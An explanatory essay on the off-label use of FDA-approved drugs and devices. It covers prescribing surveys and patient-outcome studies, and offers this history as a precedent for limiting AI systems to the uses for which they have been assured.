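# Off-label use of drugs and medical devices as a precedent for use limits on AI

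## Approval for stated uses and freedom to prescribe for others

Gabapentin is a prescription drug that Pfizer sells in the United States as Neurontin. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved it in 1993. Pfizer's label, *NEURONTIN- gabapentin capsule*, lists two uses. One is treating postherpetic neuralgia, the pain that can persist after shingles, in adults. The other is treating partial onset seizures, which begin in one part of the brain, in people with epilepsy aged three or older, and only alongside other treatment. Doctors also prescribe it for conditions that are not on the label. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report written for Congress, lists nerve pain from diabetes, menopausal hot flashes, attention deficit disorder and bipolar disorder. Gabapentin was the fifth most prescribed drug in the country in 2024, with 58.9 million prescriptions,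 according to I.M. Matters' *Increase in gabapentin dispensing highlights need for awareness of adverse effects* (2025).

The two uses on Pfizer's label are the drug's indications. An *indication* is a disease or condition, in a stated group of patients, for which the FDA has approved a medical product. The *label* is the approved information that comes with the product, including its indications, doses and warnings. It is a long technical document for doctors and contains much more than the sticker on a pharmacy bottle. *Off-label use* is the use of an approved or cleared product for a condition or patient group, or at a dose or by a route, that its label does not cover. Most devices are "cleared" rather than approved, as explained below.

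Prescribing gabapentin for hot flashes is therefore off-label because of the condition, and prescribing it for shingles pain in a fifteen-year-old is off-label because of the patient's age. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* gives examples involving dose and form, such as taking two tablets a day when the label specifies one, or drinking as a solution a drug that the agency approved as a capsule. Bodie also counts as off-label the long-term prescribing of a drug that its maker tested for only eight weeks.

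Calling a use off-label means only that the FDA has not reviewed the product for that use. The evidence behind the use may be strong, weak or missing. ECRI, an organisation that advises hospitals on patient safety, gives the example of tricyclic antidepressants, which doctors use as a first choice against nerve pain even though the FDA has not approved them for it.

### How evidence becomes an indication

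Federal drug law began in 1906, when Congress required sellers to state how much alcohol or opium a medicine contained and outlawed false or misleading labels. In 1938 it required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drug worked too.

The 1962 effectiveness requirement ties approval closely to particular uses, because a drug is effective against a particular condition, in particular patients, at a particular dose, and a clinical trial has to fix all three before it starts. Safety also depends on the use, since the FDA defines a drug as "safe" when its benefits outweigh its risks for that use. A side effect that is tolerable in a treatment for seizures might therefore not be tolerable in a treatment for hot flashes.

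In outline, a drug company runs trials and sends the FDA the results, along with a proposed label and details of dose, packaging and manufacture. The agency reviews the data and inspects the plant. If it is satisfied, it approves the drug and the label together for the use the evidence supports. The finished label describes the trials behind each approved use. For example, the clinical studies section of the Neurontin label that the FDA publishes has one entry for postherpetic neuralgia and one for epilepsy.

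To add a use, the company has to do much of this again, running trials in the new condition or group of patients and filing a supplemental new drug application. The FDA approved gabapentin for seizures in 1993. It extended the approval to children aged three and over in 2000, according to CenterWatch's *Neurontin (gabapentin)*, and added postherpetic neuralgia, the pain that can persist after shingles, in May 2002. Prescribing the same capsule to an adult for this pain was off-label in April 2002 but not in June, because the FDA had by then examined evidence for that use and added instructions for it to the label.

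Many off-label uses are never added to the drug's label. The trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive describes supplemental applications as uncommon, because the extra trials are long and costly, may fail, and concern a drug that the company can already sell. If the new use is approved, the company does get a period of market protection for it. But Bodie notes that recruiting for trials gets harder as an off-label use becomes more common, because patients whose doctors already prescribe the drug may not want to join a trial in which they could receive a placebo.

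Medical devices go through a different system from drugs, and for most devices it is a lighter one. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device in the riskiest class normally needs *premarket approval*, for which the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective under the conditions of use in its proposed label. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such submission, according to a figure the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). In a shorter route, called 510(k) after a section of the statute, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one that was already on the market when Congress passed the device law in 1976. The FDA then *clears* the device rather than approving it. According to Bodie, only about 1% of devices go through a process comparable to drug approval.

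Clearance still depends on the use that the maker names, as the facts of *Buckman* show. In 1984 AcroMed asked the FDA to clear a bone-screw device for spinal surgery. The agency refused, then refused a second application in 1985, partly because the device posed potential risks that other spinal systems did not. AcroMed and its consultants, the Buckman Company, then split the device into plates and screws, renamed the parts, and applied with a new *intended use*, in the long bones of the arms and legs. In US law, a product's intended use is the use that its seller objectively intends, judged from claims, design and circumstances. The FDA cleared the parts in February 1986. Surgeons still put the screws into spines, and some 2,300 lawsuits over the devices followed.

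### Who regulates the product and who regulates the doctor

The FDA had twice turned down the spinal use, but surgeons who went ahead with it were not breaking federal law. This is because the FDA regulates products and the companies that make them, while the states license and oversee doctors and pharmacists. The Federation of State Medical Boards, quoted in Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, traces this division to the Tenth Amendment, under which states make the laws that protect their citizens' health, safety and welfare. Congress built the federal drug statute around that arrangement and gave the FDA no general authority over the practice of medicine.

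Once a drug is on the market, a licensed doctor may prescribe it for an unapproved use that they judge medically appropriate. The FDA can limit this freedom for some risky drugs by imposing a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of safety conditions such as certified prescribers or enrolled patients. Otherwise, the checks on the doctor come from the state licensing board, the insurer that may decline to pay, and the patient who may sue after a bad result. American doctors generally do not have to write the reason for a prescription on it, so a pharmacist can fill an off-label prescription without knowing that it is off-label.

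Congress wrote doctors' freedom to use medical devices off-label into law in 1997, in section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024). Under this section, nothing in the relevant chapter may "limit or interfere with" a clinician's freedom to use any lawfully sold device on a patient for any condition, so long as clinician and patient have a genuine clinical relationship. The section also preserves the government's existing power to restrict how a device is sold, distributed or labelled, and leaves in place any existing ban on promoting unapproved uses.

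Section 396 mentions only devices. Drug and Device Law, a legal blog, notes that litigants have tried to extend it to drugs. Doctors are free to prescribe drugs off-label mostly because the statute never gave the FDA the power to stop them.

The Supreme Court's best-known remark on off-label use, made in a 2001 case over bone screws, calls such use of devices an "accepted and necessary corollary of the FDA's mission to regulate in this area" without interfering directly in medical practice. Patients with screws in their spines had sued the Buckman Company under state law, claiming that it had misled the FDA about the devices' intended use. The Court ruled against them, holding that policing fraud on a federal agency is the agency's own job and that federal law displaces such state claims. It also reasoned that if a company seeking clearance for one use risked lawsuits in fifty states over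 others, it might not apply at all, and patients would lose devices with valuable off-label uses.

That sentence is good evidence of how the Court understood the system, but it does not establish that any particular off-label use is sound, or that Congress could not restrict one. The case was about who may sue over false statements to a regulator, and the sentence is part of the reasoning for that ruling. Nobody had asked the Court whether surgeons were entitled to put the screws into spines. Bexis (2021), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend manufacturers, treats the sentence as something the Court "determined", and cites a footnote in the same opinion according to which physicians may prescribe both drugs and devices off-label.

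### Contraindicated, unapproved and experimental use

Three other practices are easy to confuse with off-label use.

A *contraindication* is a reason to withhold a treatment because its risks clearly outweigh its benefits. For example, an allergy to aspirin is a contraindication to taking it. Off-label prescribing is usually for a use the label doesn't mention, whereas a contraindicated treatment has a known reason against it.

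An *unapproved product* has no approved use at all. Ketamine and its chemical relative esketamine illustrate how this differs from off-label use. Ketamine has long been approved as an anaesthetic, so a psychiatrist who gives it for depression is using an approved drug off-label. Esketamine nasal spray had no US approval until March 2019, when the FDA approved it for depression that had resisted other treatment. Before then, doctors could not prescribe it off-label because it had no approved label. Patients can sometimes get an unapproved product outside a trial through expanded access, which is a separate mechanism with its own requirements, as the University of Washington's *GUIDANCE Expanded Access* explains.

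*Experimental* or *investigational* use is research, and it differs from off-label treatment in its purpose, though the drug and even the dose may be identical. A doctor who prescribes gabapentin to relieve one woman's hot flashes is practising medicine, but a doctor who gives it to half of a group of volunteers and a placebo to the other half, to find out whether it works, is running an experiment that an ethics board has to oversee. UT Southwestern's *"Off-Label" and Investigational Use of Approved Drugs and Biologics* makes the same distinction. In a 1998 information sheet, which it withdrew in April 2024, the FDA also asked practising doctors to be well informed about the product, to have a firm scientific rationale, and to keep records of its effects. It did not ask them for the controlled comparison that would show whether the use works. Doctors can therefore treat many patients off-label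 without producing the evidence the FDA would need to approve the use.

### The question for AI

Developers of artificial intelligence face a version of the problem that the 1962 law created for drug companies. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks, including drafting a contract, writing software and answering a question about a rash. *Assurance* is evidence, checked before and during use, that a system is acceptably safe and works for a stated purpose. The stated purpose matters, as it does in a drug trial, because a test showing that a model summarises hospital notes accurately is rather weak evidence that it gives sound advice on doses.

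If every use needs its own test cases, expert reviewers and monitoring, then the work of assurance grows with the number of uses. For a general-purpose model, no one can even list them all. An obvious way to keep the work manageable is to do what a drug company does: choose a few uses, gather good evidence for those, and rule out the rest.

The result would be a *narrowly assured AI system*, meaning one whose evidence of safety covers only a few stated uses, though it may be able to do much more. The developer or a regulator would then need *use limits*, which are rules, contract terms or technical barriers meant to keep a product within its assured uses. Examples include a clause in the terms of service that forbids medical advice and a filter that blocks medical questions.

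Whether the limits hold is something one can measure, at least in principle. *Leakage* is the share of a product's actual use that falls outside its assured uses:

leakage = use outside the assured uses ÷ all use

Leakage is the share of use that the original evidence does not cover. If a company assures a system for summarising contracts, and 200,000 of the million requests the system receives in a month are for something else, leakage is 20%. The same measure works for a drug, with the label's indications as the assured uses. *Outpatient Off-Label Gabapentin Use for Psychiatric Indications Among U.S. Adults, 2011–2016* found that under 1% of outpatient gabapentin use was for approved indications, which puts leakage above 99%. Leakage counts uses, not injuries, so a high figure can include a lot of harmless or even excellent practice, as with the tricyclics.

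A developer that assures an AI system for only a few uses, and tries to confine it to them, saves money because it leaves most of what the system can do untested. Safety then depends on how much of the actual use stays within those limits, and on what happens to people when it does not. The United States has approved drugs for stated uses in this way for more than sixty years, with restraints mainly on the seller and wide freedom for the doctor. The question is what that experience predicts for AI systems limited in the same way.

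## Surveys of use: how much falls outside the label

To measure off-label use of a drug, researchers need to know both what doctors prescribed and why. American pharmacy and insurance records reliably show what was prescribed but often don't show why, because doctors don't have to write the reason on a prescription. The usually quoted figure, that about one prescription in five is off-label, comes from a survey in which doctors reported both the drug and the reason.

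### The 2001 survey of office doctors

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used data from the National Disease and Therapeutic Index, a continuing survey by the market research company IMS Health. Some 3,500 doctors reported on their patients over two consecutive working days each quarter, listing each drug and the diagnosis it was used to treat. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006), the 2001 data covered 403,957 doctor-patient encounters.

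The researchers studied the 100 most used drugs and 60 others they picked at random from the remaining common ones. These 160 drugs accounted for about 725 million prescriptions a year nationally. The researchers sorted every pairing of a drug with a diagnosis into one of three groups: FDA-approved uses, off-label uses with strong scientific support, and off-label uses with little or none. A use counted as strongly supported if Drugdex, a standard reference work on drugs, listed at least good evidence that the drug worked for it, from controlled trials or rigorous observation of patients.

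Off-label use came to 150 million prescriptions, or 21% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 127 to 173 million. Of those, 73% had little or no scientific support (61% to 84%). Multiplying the two gives the share of all use that was both off-label and poorly supported:

0.21 × 0.73 ≈ 0.15

About 15% of use, or 109 million prescriptions, was off-label with little evidence behind it. Another 6% was off-label with good evidence. An estimated 73% of off-label use had little evidence, and the uncertainty in that estimate alone means the 15% could be anywhere from about 13% to 18%.

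Off-label rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the class of drug. Off-label use made up 46% of all use for anticonvulsants and for heart drugs other than those for cholesterol and blood pressure. For asthma drugs it was 42%, according to *One of every five medications approved for certain diagnoses are prescribed*, a summary from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the federal body that helped fund the study. Diabetes drugs had the lowest rate, according to MDLinx's *Off-label drug use*. They were also the only class in which well-supported off-label use was more common than poorly supported use. In psychiatry, 96% of off-label use had limited support or none.

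Gabapentin had the highest off-label share of any single drug, at 83%, just ahead of the antidepressant amitriptyline at 81%. About two-thirds of gabapentin's off-label use lacked good evidence, including its use for bipolar disorder and chronic pain. The rest, about 28% of all gabapentin use, was supported, including its use for migraine prevention and certain diabetic conditions. The 83% may be slightly low, because Dartmouth Medical School lists shingles pain as an approved use as of 2001, but the FDA did not approve gabapentin for it until May 2002.

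Little about a drug other than its class predicted how much of its use would be off-label.

### Estimates since 2001

The 21% figure is now a quarter of a century old, but new papers still cite it in their opening paragraphs, including *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*. One reason is that few sources can replace it. The index behind it is one of a handful that link drugs to diagnoses, according to *Off-Label Prescribing of Psychotropic Medication, 2005–2013*. The insurance claims databases that researchers use most do not make that link for each prescription. Some sources also misreport the study behind the figure. AHRQ wrongly gives the number of drugs as 500, and UChicago Medicine's *Off-label use* (2009) credits the 2006 study with an off-label rate of 74% for anticonvulsants, while the study's abstract gives 46%.

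The best later estimate for American outpatients comes from *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025). The paper uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a federal survey that links the illnesses households report to the medicines they take. The sample included 46,770 people and 1.6 million prescriptions for 348 drugs from 2016 to 2021.

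The study put off-label use at 25% on a broad test and 43.5% on a narrow one. The broad test counted a prescription as on-label if the patient had any condition for which the FDA had approved the drug. The narrow test also required that condition to be the one the household linked to the prescription. If someone with epilepsy takes gabapentin for diabetic nerve pain, the prescription is on-label under the broad test, because of the epilepsy, but off-label under the narrow test.

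Blankart and Lichtenberg lead with the 25% figure and note that it is close to earlier estimates. But Radley and colleagues classed each drug by the diagnosis the doctor was treating, which is much closer to the narrow test. By that test, off-label use looks about twice as common as in 2001. Some of the gap is probably measurement error, because people describe their own conditions imprecisely, and a badly described condition will often fail to match the label.

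Other estimates are both higher and lower. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite an analysis by Bradford, Turner and Williams of a federal survey of doctors' offices, in which the off-label share rose from 29.9% in 1993 to 38.3% in 2008. In a Quebec cohort study, the share was 11%. In Blankart and Lichtenberg's own data, the broad measure fell from 27% in 2016 to 22% in 2021. The methods behind these numbers differ too much to show a reliable long-run trend. The numbers support little more than a range of roughly 20% to 45% for American outpatients.

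The share also varies by type of drug, much as it did in 2001. On the broad test, 5% of prescriptions for metabolic drugs were off-label, compared with 68% for drugs acting on the genital and urinary tract.

Berger, Chandra and Garthwaite studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1995 and 2019 and found that off-label use reached as much as 43% of prescriptions within six months of approval (reported in Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, 2025). By then, doctors had had little time to learn much about the drugs in ordinary practice.

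Most surveys ignore a second way to depart from the label, which is to prescribe a drug despite a contraindication, a condition that makes the drug inadvisable for that patient. Blankart and Lichtenberg also checked for contraindications and found one for 54% of prescriptions. Only a third of prescriptions were for an approved condition in a patient with no contraindication. The 54% seems too high to take at face value, since the study treated every entry in a large database of contraindications as equally serious. Still, contraindications were more common among on-label prescriptions (56%) than off-label ones (49%), so a prescription for an approved condition can go against the label's warnings.

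### Gabapentin, children, cancer and semaglutide

Gabapentin is near the top of the range. Its off-label share was 83% in 2001 and above 99% in 2011–2016, though the two figures come from different surveys and methods. Prescriptions per thousand people rose from 79.5 in 2010 to 177.6 in 2024, according to I.M. Matters. If the off-label share stayed near those levels, nearly all of that growth was in uses the FDA had not reviewed. Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, had helped start this off-label use in the 1990s by promoting the drug for unapproved uses.

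Off-label use is also common in children's medicine, but there the reason is that companies have often tested drugs only in adults. The rates depend heavily on what is counted. *Off-label Prescribing to Children in the United States Outpatient Setting* (Bazzano, Mangione-Smith and colleagues, 2009) sampled 7,901 visits from 2001 to 2004 at which a child received a prescription, and found off-label prescribing at 62% of them. A later study of American office visits found off-label orders at 18.5% of visits, according to U.S. Pharmacist, but it also counted visits at which the doctor ordered no drug. As a share of drug orders, the same study's off-label rate was 41.9% in 2006–2008 and 47.2% in 2012–2015, according to HMP Global Learning Network. For newborns it was about 83%.

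Hospital figures are higher still. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Off-label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization*, pooled 45 studies from around the world and found that 56% of prescriptions to children in hospital were off-label or for unlicensed drugs. *Off-Label Prescribing in Pediatric Population*, a review of work published from 2012 to 2022, gives rates from individual studies that range from 3.3% outside hospital in Italy to 94% in an Irish intensive care unit for newborns.

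Blankart and Lichtenberg cite an estimate that 41% of drug use in cancer care was off-label between 1997 and 2007, and other papers repeat a figure of 50% to 75%. A cancer drug's label typically specifies the tumour, the stage and the treatments a patient has already had, so giving the drug one step earlier in treatment can be off-label.

Semaglutide is a clear example of how the count of off-label use depends on how one defines the approved use. Novo Nordisk sells the same molecule as Ozempic, which the FDA approved for type 2 diabetes, and as Wegovy, which it approved for obesity. Doctors have widely prescribed Ozempic for weight loss. That is a large departure from the approved use if one looks at the brand, but a smaller one if one looks at the family of drugs.

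Across the whole family of GLP-1 drugs, almost no new users were outside the approved uses. Yeo and colleagues found that the share of new users with no approved indication for any of these drugs rose from 0.21% in 2019 to 0.37% in 2023, according to Healio's *GLP-1 receptor agonist prescriptions for obesity have risen in those without diabetes* (2024). By this count, a patient with obesity but no diabetes who took Ozempic was within the approved uses, because the FDA had approved a sister product for obesity.

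Silva Gordon (2025) reports in *Off-label use of Semaglutides Continued to Grow in 2022* that, among people with employer insurance, the share of Ozempic users with a diabetes diagnosis fell from 92% in 2018 to 77% in 2021. In a survey of American adults published in 2026, *GLP-1/GIP Uptake, Indication, and Access Pathways Among US Adults*, 41% of people who had used a GLP-1 or GIP drug had used Ozempic, and about a third of those who wanted to lose weight had taken Ozempic. Together, these figures mean that around 37% of Ozempic users took it for weight loss.

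The same 2026 survey suggests that medical records miss some off-label use. It classed 4.2% of all users as probably cosmetic, with no approved reason to take any of the drugs, more than ten times the figure from Yeo and colleagues. Axios' *Charted* (2024) explains that Yeo and colleagues' data came from a network of health records, left out prescriptions from online platforms and often lacked patients' weight in the earlier years. In the survey, the cosmetic-use rate was 1.4% among people who got the drug through a clinic and an ordinary pharmacy, and 11.1% among those who used other channels.

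### Stents and bone graft

Off-label rates for devices can be as high as those for drugs. The best-known American figures come from two registry studies of drug-eluting stents, both published in 2007. These stents are mesh tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open and slowly release a drug to stop the artery from closing again. The FDA had approved them for new blockages of limited length, but cardiologists soon used them for longer blockages, old bypass grafts and arteries that had narrowed again after earlier treatment.

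In *Outcomes and Complications Associated With Off-label and Untested Use of Drug-Eluting Stents*, Beohar and colleagues followed 5,541 patients, 47% of whom had received the stent for an off-label or untested use. The off-label group did worse in the first 30 days. Over the rest of the year, its rate of death, heart attack and clotting in the stent was similar to the on-label group's, but more of its patients needed another procedure. In *Clinical Outcomes and Stent Thrombosis Following Off-label Use of Drug-Eluting Stents*, Win and colleagues found that 55% of 3,323 patients had received the stent off-label. Within a year, 17.5% of the off-label patients had died, had a heart attack or needed the same artery treated again, compared with 8.9% of the others.

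The patients treated outside the label had more difficult disease to begin with, and statistical adjustment removes only part of that difference, so the second result does not establish that off-label use caused their worse outcomes. A cardiologist deciding whether to use the stent off-label needs to know how the same patient would do with an older stent or with surgery, and neither comparison measures that.

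Infuse, a Medtronic bone graft containing a protein that makes bone grow, had an even higher rate of off-label use. The FDA first approved it in 2002 for one kind of operation, fusing bones of the lower spine from the front with a particular metal cage. Ong and colleagues, in a 2010 study of hospital records, estimated that at least 85% of American operations with this type of protein from 2003 to 2007 were off-label. Surgeons used it in the neck, for instance, and in fusions from the back.

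### Whether doctors know which uses the FDA has approved

All these counts treat off-label prescribing as a deliberate choice. Chen, Wynia and colleagues (2009), in *U.S. physician knowledge of the FDA-approved indications and evidence base*, tested whether doctors knew which uses the FDA had approved. Between November 2007 and August 2008 they mailed a questionnaire to a random national sample of 599 primary care doctors and 600 psychiatrists. The adjusted response rate was 47%, and 457 doctors completed the questionnaire, according to Fierce Pharma's *Lack of knowledge fuels off-label prescribing*.

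Each doctor saw 14 drug-condition pairs, such as gabapentin for diabetic nerve pain, and had to say whether the FDA had approved each use. Some uses were approved, some were off-label with good evidence, and Drugdex rated others as unsupported or ineffective.

The doctors scored 55% on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on each pairing. The average rose to 60% when only drugs that the doctor had prescribed in the past year were counted. Forty-one percent of the doctors believed that the FDA had approved at least one use for which the evidence was uncertain or absent.

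Some of these mistakes concerned dangerous uses. At the time of the survey, the FDA was warning doctors about using the antipsychotic quetiapine in patients with dementia. Yet 13% of respondents thought the FDA had approved it for agitation in dementia, as did 19% of those who had prescribed it for that purpose, according to UChicago Medicine. *Physicians know FDA-OK'd uses for drugs half the time* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that 51% of the primary care doctors who prescribed the inhaled steroid budesonide for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease wrongly believed the FDA had approved that use. The evidence published by then indicated that budesonide did not work for the disease.

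The better the evidence for a use, however, the more likely doctors were to believe that the FDA had approved it, with a rank correlation of 0.74. They seem to have had a fair idea of which treatments work and assumed that the FDA had approved them. Caleb Alexander, a co-author of the survey, told O'Reilly that the label is not doctors' main source of information when they prescribe, and that this may often be appropriate. He was more worried about mistaken beliefs where a drug is ineffective or too risky.

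The neurologist Steven Novella, writing on the blog Science-Based Medicine, thought the test made doctors look worse than they were. He argued that doctors could easily assume gabapentin was approved for diabetic nerve pain, because it is approved for shingles pain, which is also a nerve pain, and has strong evidence for both. But he thought any prescriber should know about quetiapine. He also noted that fewer than half of the doctors replied and that the survey covered only two branches of medicine.

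A later survey found major gaps in doctors' understanding of what drug approval means, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards* (2016). Kesselheim and colleagues contacted 1,148 internists and specialists, of whom 692 replied, and asked basic questions such as whether approval implies that a drug is as effective as competing drugs.

The average doctor in the survey by Chen and colleagues was wrong about 45% of the pairings. This is a bigger problem for a use limit than the 21%, because a rule that depends on professionals keeping to the assured uses is weaker if they often misjudge which uses those are. Jerry Avorn of Brigham and Women's Hospital told O'Reilly that it is "terribly, terribly hard" for a practitioner to keep up with thousands of indications.

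### What the counts leave out

Some uses have no recorded reason, which makes the off-label share uncertain. The FDA approved the antidepressant trazodone in 1981 for depression only, and doctors now mostly prescribe it for insomnia. Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, and Kadiyala and colleagues report that 4.5% of these had no diagnosis attached. If all of those were for depression, 85% of trazodone use was off-label, and if none were, 89% was, so the missing diagnoses hardly affect the conclusion. The gap would be far larger in insurance claims, because researchers have to infer the reason for a prescription from whatever diagnoses the patient has on file.

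Even with complete records, people disagree about what is off-label. In *Polypharmacy in Pediatric Palliative Care*, doctors and pharmacists reviewed the same 951 drug treatments given to seriously ill children. The doctors called 18.4% off-label and the pharmacists 32.9%. Much of the difference came from dosage, where the pharmacists found about 138 departures from the label and the doctors about 32. Studies that match drugs to diagnoses, as most of the large ones do, miss unapproved doses.

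The counts also give every departure from the label the same weight. The FDA has approved the antidepressant escitalopram for generalised anxiety disorder but has not approved citalopram for it, although citalopram contains the same molecule together with its mirror image. Prescribing citalopram for that disorder is a tiny departure, but it adds as much to the total as giving quetiapine to someone with dementia. Novella makes a related point about the 73%. When a doctor gives a child a drug that companies have tested only in adults, a study can class the use as having no scientific support even if the child has the condition on the label.

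A high off-label share can mean that the label is out of date. *Outdated prescription drug labeling* reports that Medicare and most private insurers decide which cancer treatments to pay for with the help of a compendium, in which experts list the uses they consider sound, on-label or off. Experts outside the FDA have therefore reviewed much off-label cancer treatment. There is also some evidence that oncologists respond to disappointing trial results. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes drugs that lost one approved use but stayed on sale for another. Doctors could have kept prescribing them off-label, but use fell once trials failed to confirm that the drugs worked.

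It is harder to judge whether trazodone's 20 million off-label prescriptions a year are a problem. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors not to use it for insomnia, but Kadiyala and colleagues cite two systematic reviews that concluded it was effective.

Because the raw off-label share is a poor guide to risk, *Prioritizing Future Research on Off-Label Prescribing* (Walton, Schumock and colleagues, 2008) ranked drugs by how urgently their off-label uses needed study. The ranking combined the volume of poorly supported use, from data for 2005 to mid-2007, with safety warnings, cost, time on the market and marketing spending. Some drugs ranked high however the researchers weighted these factors. Quetiapine headed that list, followed by the blood thinner warfarin. Trazodone was also on it, but gabapentin, which had the highest off-label share in the 2001 survey, was not.

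## Cohort studies, trials and case reports: what off-label use does to patients

The best evidence on whether off-label prescribing harms adults comes from Quebec, where a research team had family doctors record why they started and stopped each drug, which ordinary records often leave out. Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed 46,021 patients through 151,305 new prescriptions. After statistical adjustment, doctors stopped drugs because of side effects at a 44% higher rate when the use was off-label. Nearly all of the excess was in uses without strong scientific evidence.

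### The Quebec records

The doctors used an experimental electronic health record called MOXXI (Medical Office of the XXIst Century), described in *Detection of adverse drug events in e-prescribing and administrative health data*. To prescribe a new drug, a doctor had to pick the patient's condition from a list of the drug's known on-label and off-label uses. To stop a drug or change its dose, the doctor had to pick a reason, such as an adverse reaction, an allergic response or lack of effect. The study counted an adverse drug event whenever a doctor stopped a drug because of an adverse or allergic reaction.

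The lead author had already checked these records against patients' charts, with help from the doctors who wrote them. In his doctoral thesis, *Novel use of electronic health record (EHR) to estimate the prevalence of off-label prescribing*, Eguale (2012) found that the system captured 98.5% of the reasons for treatment and that 97% of the reasons it held were correct. But it captured only 67% of the times doctors stopped a drug or changed a dose.

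The team compared each condition with the uses Health Canada had approved for the drug. It did not count departures from the label in dose or patient age, so it underestimated the off-label share. Like the 2001 American survey, it took its ratings of the evidence from a standard drug reference, but it also required at least one randomised trial for evidence to count as strong.

MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* reports that 17,847 prescriptions, or 11.8%, were off-label by this test, and that 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence. In the table of results, a person-month is one patient taking one drug for one month. The hazard ratio compares the rate of adverse events with the rate for on-label use, adjusted for the type and age of the drug, the patient's age, sex and other illnesses, the number of drugs taken, and how much of the patient's care came from the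 same doctor.

| Use | Share of new prescriptions | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-label | 88.2% | 12.5 | 1 (reference) |
| Off-label, strong evidence | 2.3% | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |
| Off-label, no strong evidence | 9.5% | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| All off-label | 11.8% | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |

The authors conclude that well-supported off-label use carries the same risk as on-label use. But few prescriptions fell into this group, so their data are also consistent with a risk up to 38% higher. The finding for poorly supported use is much more certain.

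The added risk to any one patient was small. The difference between 12.5 and 19.7 events per 10,000 person-months is 7.2, or about one extra event for every 116 years of treatment. In an earlier version of the analysis in the thesis, which has slightly different counts, doctors stopped 2.2% of new on-label prescriptions and 2.9% of off-label ones because of a reaction. MDedge's headline, that off-label prescriptions "frequently cause" adverse events, is therefore wrong about the frequency, and the study could not establish that off-label use caused the events.

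Most of the recorded reactions were also fairly mild. Among the roughly 1,100 events that the thesis sorts by type, the most common were muscle pain, nausea and headache. A few were more alarming, such as hallucinations in people taking trazodone for insomnia. The method would have missed many of the worst outcomes, because a patient with a severe reaction may go to a hospital and the family doctor may never record it.

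### Why the patients may have differed

Steven Feldman, a dermatologist at Wake Forest University, objected that nobody had randomly assigned these patients to on-label or off-label treatment. He told Boggs, in *Adverse events more common with off-label drug use*, that doctors probably used an off-label drug when the usual treatments had failed or did not exist. If so, the off-label patients were harder to treat from the start.

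The stent studies had the same weakness, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* calls *confounding by indication*: the reason for giving a treatment also affects the patient's risk of the outcome. In the thesis, adjusting for everything on the list lowered the hazard ratio only from 1.48 to 1.43. But the list does not include how severe the treated condition was or how many other drugs had already failed. Patients' general health is unlikely to explain the result, since Eguale found that people with other serious illnesses received slightly fewer off-label prescriptions than healthier people (9.6% against 11.7%). But we can infer little from this about a patient with no other illness whose insomnia has not responded to two approved drugs.

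The split by strength of evidence is a partial answer to Feldman. If difficult patients explained the whole excess, well-supported off-label use should show a similar excess, but it showed a much smaller one. However, the two groups involved different drugs. In the same practices, nearly all off-label use of the sedative oxazepam had strong evidence behind it, while none of the off-label use of trazodone or quetiapine did. The researchers adjusted only for broad classes of drug, and all three are in the same class, central nervous system drugs. Some of the apparent effect of weak evidence may therefore be a difference between oxazepam and quetiapine.

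Doctors may also have been more likely to notice side effects in off-label patients, because a doctor trying an untested use may watch the patient more closely and blame the drug sooner. The thesis argues that missed reactions would affect both groups equally. But attention seems to have mattered, because the recorded rate of reactions was higher in patients who saw the same doctor more consistently. Eguale suggests that those doctors had more chances to spot a reaction early.

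Poorly supported off-label use could plausibly harm patients, because nobody has worked out the right dose for the new condition or checked how the drug interacts with the illness. I take the Quebec result as moderate evidence that such use carries some extra risk, though the size of that risk is uncertain.

Feldman also thought the added risk too small to be worth acting on. That is often reasonable for one patient deciding about one drug, but it is less persuasive for a whole health system, given the 150 million off-label prescriptions a year in the 2001 American survey. The acceptable risk also depends on the benefit, which this analysis did not measure. The records showed when doctors stopped a drug because it wasn't working, but the study of adverse events left those cases out.

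Smaller studies have mostly not found a higher rate of adverse reactions per off-label prescription. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* followed 230 patients at an Italian children's hospital. Adverse reactions occurred with 13.0% of off-label prescriptions and 13.4% of on-label ones. Among 327 adults in intensive care at three academic medical centres, the rates were 0.67% off-label and 0.74% on-label.

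In both Italy and Quebec, though, patients taking more off-label drugs had more reactions. In the Italian study, the odds were about six times higher for children on two off-label drugs and fifteen times higher for those on three, although the true figure for three drugs could be anywhere from 3 to 87. Part of this increase may come from the total number of drugs a child takes, which is itself a strong risk factor. In Quebec, patients on eight or more drugs had nearly six times the rate of reactions of those on one or two.

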